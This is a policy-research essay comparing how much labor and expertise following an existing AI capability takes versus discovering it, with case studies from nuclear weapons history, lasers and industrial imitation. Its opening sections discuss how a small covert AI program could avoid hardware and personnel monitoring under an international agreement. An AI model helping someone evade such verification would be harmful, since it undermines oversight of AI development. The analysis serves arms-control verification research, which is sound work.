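# Following versus discovering: how many people it takes to reach an AI capability that already exists

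## What following and discovering mean, and how the people are counted

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software or proving theorems. One organization reaches a capability first, and others usually follow. Unlike the first organization, the followers start out knowing that the capability is possible, and they can use any hints about the method that have leaked or been published. Researchers disagree about how much these advantages reduce the number of people a follower needs, and about how expert those people must be.

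The disagreement matters for business because it bears on how long a leading company can keep its lead, but it probably matters more for arms control. Several groups of researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI until someone can do it safely. Such an agreement has to account for covert programs, which are AI development that a state or company hides because the agreement forbids it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) plans for likely violators that include a highly competent state with secret data centers.

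Hardware only partly reveals such a program. Analysts measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect.

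Scher puts the population relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, a group small enough to watch as long as humans, not AI systems, do most of the research. Personnel monitoring means checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers, employment records and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that it works because large groups keep secrets badly, and notes that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. It also concedes that a violator might use only a small, well-vetted group. Both arguments depend on how many people frontier work requires, but a covert program may not need to work at the frontier. If following takes a dozen competent engineers, the program could be too small to notice, and its staff might not be on any list of people to watch.

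### How a large model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages that use labor and computing power in very different proportions. Developers and data workers first collect and clean training data, which can take a lot of labor. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples, human feedback and automatic rewards for correct answers. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of labor, although machine-generated data is reducing that labor. Developers then add the chat interface and safety filters, and run the service.

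A list of stages leaves out the experiments, where a follower makes most of its savings. A team tests its choices on a small scale before the final training run, the one large computation that produces the finished model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents this for SmolLM3, a small language model that the company trained and released openly. The team ran more than 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Its standard test took about a day and a half on eight H100 chips. Then a fault that had not shown up in the small tests forced the team to restart the main run after a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training. Experiments and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

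Each stage needs different kinds of workers. Researchers choose what to test and interpret the results. Infrastructure engineers make thousands of chips work together and find the bug when they don't. Data workers label, write and grade examples. Operators keep the data center running and, after release, the service. The DeepSeek-V3 paper listed 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025).

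Knowing the answer in advance helps researchers most, because it spares them some dead ends. It does much less for an engineer whose training run has crashed, and nothing for the operator. Even for researchers, the saving is limited. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the American leaders, still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments presumably look for new ideas rather than other companies' old ones, so the figures put only a loose upper limit on the saving.

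### Discovery, replication and emulation

An organization is in the frontier setting when it tries to be the first to reach a capability, without knowing whether or how it can be reached. Fast following means reaching a capability soon after someone else has shown it to be possible. A follower can do this by replication or emulation. Replication is an attempt to rebuild a particular system as it was, while emulation aims for similar capability by any method. Cottier (2022) uses the two terms in the same way in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*.

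Following looks harder when it is defined as replication. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, defines replication strictly: a team trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture and scores within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. By that standard, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, was not successfully replicated for 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B. Yet DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Timing followers by replications alone would therefore make OpenAI's lead look more than three times as long as it was. Replications are convenient to study because they have a declared target and a clear finish. But most followers want the capability and don't need an exact copy, and there is little reason to expect a covert program to differ.

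Some apparent followers would have reached the capability without the leader. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have discovered a model like GPT-3, or the regularities behind it, about six months later, with a range of one to eighteen months. A follower's speed therefore overstates how much it learned from the leader, and nobody can directly observe by how much.

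Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is neither replication nor emulation, because the thief gets a working copy without having to know how to make one.

### What a follower may know

An existence proof is knowing only that someone has achieved a capability. A hint is any information about the method that lets a follower rule out approaches. Followers vary widely in how much they know, from the existence proof alone to increasingly informative hints.

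1. The capability exists. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought this the largest single piece of information that the United States gave away about the atomic bomb. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer."
2. How the system behaves in use. Customers can measure its speed, its price and its characteristic mistakes. They can also save its outputs and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.
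3. Partial technical remarks: a sentence in a press release, an aside in an interview, a rumor. Epoch AI counts gossip between researchers among the ways in which ideas spread from leading companies to poorer ones.
4. A full written method. OpenAI at first held back the complete version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for fear of misuse, but published a technical description and a smaller model. Researchers at Brown University replicated the full one from that description and open-source tools before OpenAI released it, as AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023) records.
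5. Code, which settles hundreds of details that a paper skips. Teams now seldom start from nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot based the architecture of its Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's, and Hugging Face compares several free software packages for training large models, two of which it rates as hard for beginners.
6. A person who did the work. Since the second half of 2025 at least five key DeepSeek researchers have left for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

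Wiener's fifty percent is a figure of speech. Nobody has measured it, and being halfway to an answer doesn't mean needing half the staff. But the mechanism behind it is sound. When an experiment fails, a discoverer has to wonder whether the whole idea is hopeless, while a follower knows that only this attempt was wrong. A follower can also raise money more easily. In the GPT-3 case studies, Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about what the model could do as the most important accelerant, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that such a model was worth building.

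The upper rungs provide knowledge that published papers leave out. Hugging Face complains that papers show only what worked and omit the debugging. Someone who worked on the project also remembers the failures and brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not convey. A follower doesn't need to climb the rungs in order. It might hire a veteran of a project that published nothing, or have the complete architecture of a rival's model but know nothing about its training data. Most real followers are on different rungs for different parts of the system.

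### Four ways of counting the people

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. Meta's own paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors. Both figures can be right because they count different things. Hugging Face's estimate covers only pretraining, by people who have a proven design and enough chips, and it adds that post-training, other languages and images would each take a few more people. Meta's count covers nearly everyone it chose to credit for an entire family of models. Arguments about how few people following takes often go wrong by comparing different kinds of count.

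The core team consists of the people who directly built and tested a model. Rethink Priorities put it at 25 for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B, applying one standard to both. Companies' own lists follow no common standard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 85 "core contributors" among 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 among 529 for Llama 3, and 712 among 1,254 for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek listed 18 core contributors among 194 names for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. The core makes up 9 to 57 percent of these lists, and much of that spread must come from how each company assigns titles.

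The size of DeepSeek's team depends heavily on who is counted. Zegart and Johnston found 223 authors across the company's first five papers, 31 of whom had worked on all five. Someone could cite the 18 to make DeepSeek look small or the 223 to make it look large, and both figures would be accurate. The company also changed whom it credited as an author. Its first paper thanked 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design without listing them as authors, but 40 of them were listed as authors later. By April 2026 the research and engineering list for its V4 model had grown to nearly 300 names, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

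The whole organization is larger than any author list, because lists usually omit the people who build and maintain data centers, the suppliers' staff and the product teams. OpenAI's count for GPT-4 excludes Microsoft, which designed the infrastructure. The Manhattan Project is the extreme case. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers and administrators, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Only a small part of that workforce did physics. The wider count is often the relevant one for detection, because electricians can talk to inspectors just as researchers can.

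A headcount does not measure expertise. Rethink Priorities estimated that, at 2022 prices, a group with about $10 million for computing would need about four people to copy GPT-3, with two years of experience between them in training models of at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With about $2 million, the group would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI companies had, because the smaller budget leaves no money for failed runs and the people would have to succeed almost at once. These are one analyst's rough estimates for a model that is now very old, but they show that a program needing only four people can still be out of reach for a group that cannot recruit people with the right expertise.

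Analysts also measure total labor in person-months, the number of people multiplied by the months each of them works. If rebuilding a model takes 120 person-months, a team of twenty would finish in six months and a team of five in two years.

Work on real projects divides less neatly. Five people must cover every specialty that the twenty covered, so each has to know more, and the final training run takes weeks or months however few people are watching it. But a slow team can also use hints that appear while it works, which may reduce the 120 person-months. In an open race, taking two years would be a serious disadvantage because the leaders would have moved on. Under an agreement that has halted the leaders, a covert team loses much less by waiting, though it has to keep its secret four times as long.

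## The view that following takes few people

The argument that a very small team can follow is that it can skip much of what a discoverer's staff do. Many of those staff work on ideas that fail, and others write tools that nobody has written before. In AI, a follower can also download a lot of the software and rent the chips. A few competent engineers might then be able to do the rest.

The existence proof mostly makes the spending easier to justify, while hints shorten the search.

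### Searching and building

Suppose that 20 approaches to some capability look equally promising and exactly one works. A team needs 6 person-months to test an approach, and another 60 to build the full system once it has found the right one. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI system.

A discoverer without hints tests the approaches in random order. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point, so the average number of trials is (20 + 1)/2, or 10.5. Those trials take 63 person-months, and the build brings the total to 123. A follower that has heard enough to rule out 17 of the approaches expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 trials, which take 12 person-months, or 72 with the build. In general the expected labor is t(n + 1)/2 + b, where n is the number of approaches left, t is the labor per test and b is the labor of building. Learning which approaches to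 ignore reduces n but not b.

| Expected person-months | Discoverer, 20 approaches | Follower, 3 approaches | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 63 | 12 | 81% |
| Search plus a build of 60 | 123 | 72 | 41% |
| Search plus a build of 10 | 73 | 22 | 70% |

If the project has to finish in a year, the hint cuts the team needed from about ten people to six when the build is large, and from about six to two when it is small. So the case for tiny teams depends at least as much on the build being small as on the quality of the hints.

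AI seems to support this view, because published code reduces the work of building as well as searching. Hugging Face's estimate of two or three people for pretraining depends on others having already done nearly all of the searching and much of the building. In practice, though, building also involves a lot of searching, as Hugging Face's restart of SmolLM3 showed.

So far, the discoverer in the example has known that one of the 20 approaches works. Real discoverers don't know this. Suppose the discoverer thinks there is an even chance that none of them works. If none does, it uses 120 person-months finding out. On average, it then uses 121.5 person-months for a one-in-two chance of success, or 243 for each success. An existence proof lowers that to 123. Because a successful project needs the same labor either way, a count of the staff on successful projects would miss this difference, but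 it would matter a great deal to whoever has to approve the budget.

In the same example, a follower who knows that one of the 20 approaches works can be certain of the last one after 19 failures. A discoverer who began with even odds that one of them worked should give the last approach one chance in 21, and would probably have quit long before. Real followers are somewhere in between, since an existence proof establishes only that some method works, which may not be on their list.

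Even an unreliable hint is worth having. With no hint, a follower expects to need 123 person-months. A follower who trusts a false hint wastes three trials and then has to search the other 17 approaches, which raises the expected total to only 132. If the hint is as likely to be true as false, the expected total is 102. This supports the few-people view, because rumors are much easier to get than documents.

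### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one without using any secrets. The "Nth country" in the experiment's name was whichever country would get the bomb next. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory.

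The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, gives the fullest account of the rules. The physicists could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally give them hints through facial expressions. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it on paper, and weapons designers they never met calculated the result and sent it back. This was a great help, because a real follower would have had to run those tests or find someone else who could calculate the results.

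The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The team worked on it part-time for nearly three years, which amounted to about three person-years of labor. It produced a design for a bomb that an airplane or truck could carry, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The team could have finished sooner, but it chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because that was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

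Dobson later said that the team's big advantage over the Manhattan Project's physicists was "that we knew it could work." General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, similarly testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that "the thing went off" (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*). But the team also had two decades of published science that the Manhattan Project had lacked, and it listed both this and knowing that a bomb could work as advantages. The laboratory didn't run a second team without the literature, so nobody can say how much each advantage reduced the effort needed.

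Nobody built the design, and it isn't clear how good it was. The two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote an official critique that government censors have heavily redacted, and the sentences that survive mostly express doubt. The reviewers' calculations, made with computer programs the team didn't have, disagreed with some of the team's numbers, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that "we have no evidence that it was a success," apart from one comment that Dobson remembered decades later.

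Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the team's report, introduced the team's briefings by telling officials that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department official who had attended a briefing called the design workable. The laboratory that employed Frank had sponsored the experiment, and his reasons for calling it a success are still secret, but the laboratory evidently believed at the time that the design would work. Frank said the three physicists were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and he did not think that just any three could have produced the design.

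The more serious limit on generalizing from the experiment is that designing a weapon is a small part of making one. An appendix to the team's report gave a typical cost of $60 million for the plant that would produce the nuclear material, and several hundred people would have to run it. If "several hundred" means 300, they would put in 3,600 person-months in the first year, a hundred times the labor of the design. Building the plant would take additional workers. The experiment supports the narrower claim that three capable beginners can do the reading, thinking and calculating once they know that an answer exists.

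### The Smyth Report and the spies

The Soviet Union had to do all the work of building an atomic bomb, and it had unusually good hints. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The historian Michael Gordin explained in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that the rule was to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. Under that rule, the book could still save a follower a year or more on a hard question, and it answered many questions at once.

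Reed and Kramish (1996) write in *Trinity at Dubna* that Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies of the Smyth Report in Russian by the end of 1945, and that scientists on the Soviet project used it as a textbook. According to Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, the report served as a general guide to the methods of producing bomb material, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the project. Readers could also guess from its omissions which paths had probably failed. Groves had concentrated on protecting technical details, while his critics in Washington worried that the general outline would save the Soviets more time. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong," as the worked example would predict, because the outline is what rules out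 approaches.

The example leaves out that the primer made the project less dependent on people who already knew the field, because newcomers could learn the basics from a book. It could not teach them everything. According to von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, countries that wanted the bomb found the report "pedagogically useful" but had to fill in the details themselves.

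Soviet spies supplied some of those details. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, separately passed on the basic design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviets copied it for their first test. Gordin estimates that spies supplied about 1,000 highly relevant pages in total, while *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates about 10,000 pages of technical material.

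Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the Soviet project and the intelligence services, allowed only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies to read the stolen documents. He suspected disinformation, so he set up parallel laboratories to check them repeatedly. Most of the scientists learned only in the late 1980s how much had come from spies. Of the two sources, therefore, only the public book reached the wider workforce. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research."

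Historians differ on how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, believes it was months or even years. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have succeeded without spies, and not much later. He concluded that governments cannot stop the bomb from spreading by guarding secrets or isolating the scientists who know them, and should track the uranium instead, which weakens the case for monitoring personnel.

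Even with all this help, the Soviets did not build the bomb any faster than the Americans had. Reed and Kramish report that the Americans took 31 months to get from their first working reactor to their first test, and the Soviets took 32. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no later nuclear program has beaten the Manhattan Project's three and a half years.

The Soviets did not need fewer people either. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project, Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), compared with a peak of nearly 129,000 for the Manhattan Project. The comparison is unfair in that about half of the Soviet total were looking for or mining uranium, whereas the Americans could ship theirs from the Belgian Congo. The figures also date from two years after the first Soviet test, when the project was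 still expanding. Even without the miners and prospectors, the Soviet project had some 300,000 people, most of them in construction.

Someone who thinks that following takes few people can reply that nuclear weapons are close to the worst case for that view, because most of the labor goes into mines, reactors and factories that every country has to build for itself. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that advanced AI does not obviously require a comparable industrial effort to purify rare materials. An AI developer needs a lot of hardware, but it usually buys chips made by others, and it can copy software for free. The Soviet headcount is therefore not a sound forecast for AI.

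The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the few-people view. According to the scaling hypothesis, current methods would be enough for far more capable systems if developers made the models large enough. If that is right, the leaders' advantage comes mostly from size, and there may be no AI equivalent of a bomb design for a follower to learn. Followers would already know roughly what to do, so a hint wouldn't save them much searching.

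### The four-minute mile

Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and five more runners broke four minutes within the next two years. The popular explanation is that Bannister removed a mental barrier by showing other runners that it was possible, though he hadn't taught them a new way to run. People in the AI industry use the story to explain why the leading companies' models stay so close in ability. Once one company has shown that something works, its rivals can stop arguing about whether to try.

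People who hold this view usually cite reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and several other companies had their own within months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, less than seven months after that first release. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 about two weeks later. The margins were small enough that the error ranges overlap.

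The Soviet project is better evidence that an existence proof can change what people do. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway says Soviet leaders did nothing with it because the German army was approaching Moscow and Beria suspected a trick. A small project began later in the war. By early 1945 it probably had no more than about 1,000 people, and that May its leaders asked for 400 more. Then the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and two weeks later Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The existence proof justified hiring hundreds of thousands of people, which is the opposite of what the few-people view might suggest.

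But competitors can also finish close together because they started with the same ideas at about the same time. John Landy, the second man to run a mile in under four minutes, had come within about two seconds of that time before Bannister's race. Physicists in several countries were pursuing similar ideas well before Hiroshima. Holloway points out that both British and Soviet calculations of whether a bomb was practical started from one paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Rivalry alone can also keep competitors close. Soviet scientists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act until February 1950, just after President Truman announced that the United States would build one. Nobody had yet proved that a hydrogen bomb could work.

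AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff, buy similar chips and face the same pressure from investors and customers. A company that releases a reasoning model a few months after OpenAI may have been working on it for a year already. Release dates alone are not enough to tell whether it followed OpenAI or was already developing such a model. One would also need to know when each company began serious work and whether it changed its plans after the first release, and companies rarely publish that information.

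Bannister's example may have inspired other runners, but each still had to run the whole mile. A company can follow quickly because it has good hints or because it assigns several hundred people to the problem, so a short gap between discovery and reproduction doesn't show that following takes few people. The staff lists of teams that reproduced reasoning models or AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) are better evidence about team size than the teams' finish dates.

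## The view that following still takes experienced people

Some researchers think that followers succeed mainly when they have done similar work before or have learned from someone who has, and that published hints only partly make up for a lack of experience. Such people have tacit knowledge. In *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis traces this idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell." If these researchers are right, even a covert program of a dozen people would have to recruit from a fairly limited pool.

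### Lasers and sapphires

The classic evidence concerns the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could build another of the simpler type in a few days.

By the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The successful laboratories had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with another laboratory. Collins traced twelve such links, and in four of them someone had worked at the other laboratory for a while. Every laboratory that taught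 another had a working laser. Twice, people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

Secrecy explains some of this. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But the people who had built a laser often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A British group tried to make them that precisely and found it impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

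Collins conceded that the laser, his chosen illustration, probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned the techniques as a student. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British laboratory and a French one built the more advanced type no more than six months after the Canadians. So the study is good evidence that contact saves time, but weaker evidence that followers need it.

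A later case took much longer. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. Laboratories in the United States, Britain and Australia tried to confirm this, but their best measurements reached only about an eighth of the highest Russian figure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a team in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and hosting a Russian physicist twice, for a week each time. The team learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to grease the thread lightly, sometimes by running it behind someone's ear. Above all, it learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a poor result.

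The Glasgow team had needed to know both that the measurement was possible and how hard it was. Collins argues that followers use the difficulty to decide how long to persevere. A follower who knows that something is possible but expects it to be easy may give up too soon, and an experienced person can correct that expectation. In this case, three weeks of contact was enough. A visit was not the only way to confirm the Russian results, since an Australian group reported the following month that it had done so independently.

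### Weapons designers

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the same idea to the atomic bomb. They argued that countries acquired the necessary skills from people who already had them or reinvented them locally. If every designer retired without training a successor, the bomb would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted one again would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a 2023 article, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

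The historical evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is that copying the bomb took longer than inventing it. This was true of both the Soviet Union and Britain, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

But these times include the years that each country spent producing plutonium, which requires reactors and chemical plants however skilled the designers are. The British case also fits the argument poorly, because Britain had experienced people, including Klaus Fuchs, and was still slow.

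Livermore, the American laboratory that later ran the Nth Country Experiment, is a better test because it didn't have to produce its own plutonium. When the United States founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, but adds that the designers were trying to build something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, using new materials and techniques. They were therefore partly discovering rather than following, and a team that had simply copied a Los Alamos bomb might have done better.

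Fully experienced nuclear weapon designers have always been rare. According to Dennis, the United States had only about 50 at the height of the Cold War, and its laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. These designers refined some of the most advanced weapons in the world, which is much more than a follower needs to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

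The sociologist Benjamin Sims objects that this account attributes too much of the knowledge to designers. In his view, it is spread across many specialties, whose members must learn to work together. Dennis similarly notes that the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons had tacit knowledge. This makes following look harder in one respect, because a follower cannot get everything it needs by hiring one famous veteran. It would have to recruit in several specialties and give those people time to become a working team.

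Countries have rarely hired veterans of foreign weapons programs. After 1991 American officials feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for hostile governments, but Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that this exodus never happened. Countries that succeeded almost always relied on their own citizens and sent some of them abroad early on, often to civilian laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. There are exceptions, such as Iran, which apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. But much of the experience that bomb programs relied on came from legal work in related fields.

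### Seventeen bomb projects

Nuclear weapons projects that began after 1970 were slower and failed more often than earlier ones, even though they had more published information to draw on. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 17 projects that had a clear commitment from a country's top leaders. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. This suggests that a lack of published information was not the main obstacle to building a bomb.

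The three successful projects were those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, according to McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book in which Hymans first presented the argument. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and the outcome of Iran's project was still undecided at the time. An average of three cases is fragile, and this one obscures the fact that South Africa finished relatively quickly.

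Hymans blames bad management. In the early projects, scientists and engineers mostly controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most of the later projects were in countries where a dictator or a small circle could overrule technical decisions. Hymans uses China, an exception among these countries, to support his argument. General Nie Rongzhen protected the project's experts from Mao's politics, and they tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Money doesn't explain the difference, because the countries that failed had been richer per person at the start of their projects than the countries that succeeded.

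Other scholars accept part of this. Hibbs (2013) agrees that good management matters but considers Hymans's general theory of project efficiency a much more ambitious claim. In the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that the evidence showed that meddling leaders caused the failures.

The count may not measure knowledge at all. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a project that never gets enough of either will fail no matter how good its designers are. That is mostly why Iraq's project failed. A partial exception came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it tried to make a single bomb within months from uranium that France and Russia had supplied. Technical problems held up that attempt too.

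The two groups of countries also differed in many ways besides experience. The early group included several of the world's leading scientific powers, while most of the later projects were in developing countries. Treaties and export controls were also supposed to stop the later projects. Hymans replies that the controls were weak until the early 1990s, and by then the slowdown was already well established. That is a fair answer on controls, but it doesn't address the difference in scientific strength.

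The count does show that information alone was not enough. Libya, the clearest example, bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant in 1997, along with the blueprints for a bomb. When inspectors came to collect the equipment after Libya gave up its program in 2003, much of it was still in the original packing crates. Libya may have lacked experienced engineers, competent managers or both, and this evidence doesn't show which.

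### The gas centrifuge

The strongest evidence against a need for rare experience comes from gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly all countries could build the basic type, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or export-controlled parts. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, he studied the histories of 21 centrifuge programs, and more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently.

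Drawing on Kemp, Milan (2025) writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fit in a school cafeteria and produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. The Nth Country team had expected a plant for bomb material to employ several hundred people. The much smaller estimate weakens the argument that fissile material always requires an industrial workforce.

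The history of the design gives some support to both views. Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a simple and reliable centrifuge, came to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce it for the US government. The United States therefore got the knowledge from someone who had already done the work. But the government then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to build centrifuges based on the Soviet design, to find out how easily others could follow. The National Security Archive, citing Kemp, says that the company's team had no more than 15 people and reports its progress after only 15 months. Zippe also wrote a report in 1960 whose specifications helped Iraqi scientists decades later, so followers could eventually read much of what he had brought to Virginia in person.

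Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but they could not learn everything by reading. Many of their centrifuges became unbalanced and broke apart. Carrigan recounts that the technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to wreck a machine spinning at 60,000 revolutions per minute or more. Nobody had told them to wear gloves. The engineers worked this out for themselves after losing some centrifuges and probably several weeks.

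Several weeks is a short time in a program that had been secretly under way for more than 15 years when Iran acknowledged it in 2003, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. It would take dozens of missing tricks like this to explain such a long delay. Hymans thinks a more likely cause is that Iran's best scientists did not want to give their rulers a bomb.

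Kemp and Hymans both put more weight on general technical and managerial competence than on previous work with nuclear weapons, though Kemp warns that countries can easily make centrifuges and Hymans says that most recent bomb projects have struggled. Kemp told MIT News that one hard part remains, knowing how to run a research and development program. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked this ability. The distinction matters for a covert AI program because the world has far more competent engineering managers than people who have trained a frontier model.

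### What imitation costs in industry

Bomb projects are few and unusual, but economists have measured how much followers save on ordinary products. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They chose companies more or less at random from the major ones in the northeastern United States, then chose products in the same way from those the companies had recently introduced. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates by the company that had made the original.

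Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators, on average, spent about 65 percent as much as innovators and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either less than 40 percent of the innovator's or more than 90 percent.

For about seven of the 48 products, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitations were not better products. In a substantial share of these cases, Mansfield says, the innovator had know-how from long, specialized experience with related products, which patents did not disclose and competitors could not easily get. In such cases, the existence proof and published hints saved the follower nothing overall. For most products, though, lack of know-how did not cancel the advantage of going second.

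The 35 percent saving is measured against the full cost of bringing a product to market, including factories, equipment and the start of marketing. An imitator has to pay for most of those too, so the saving on research alone could be much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up half of the innovator's total and that the imitator saves nothing on them. The imitator's research and development must then cost only 30 percent of the innovator's for the overall ratio to be 65 percent.

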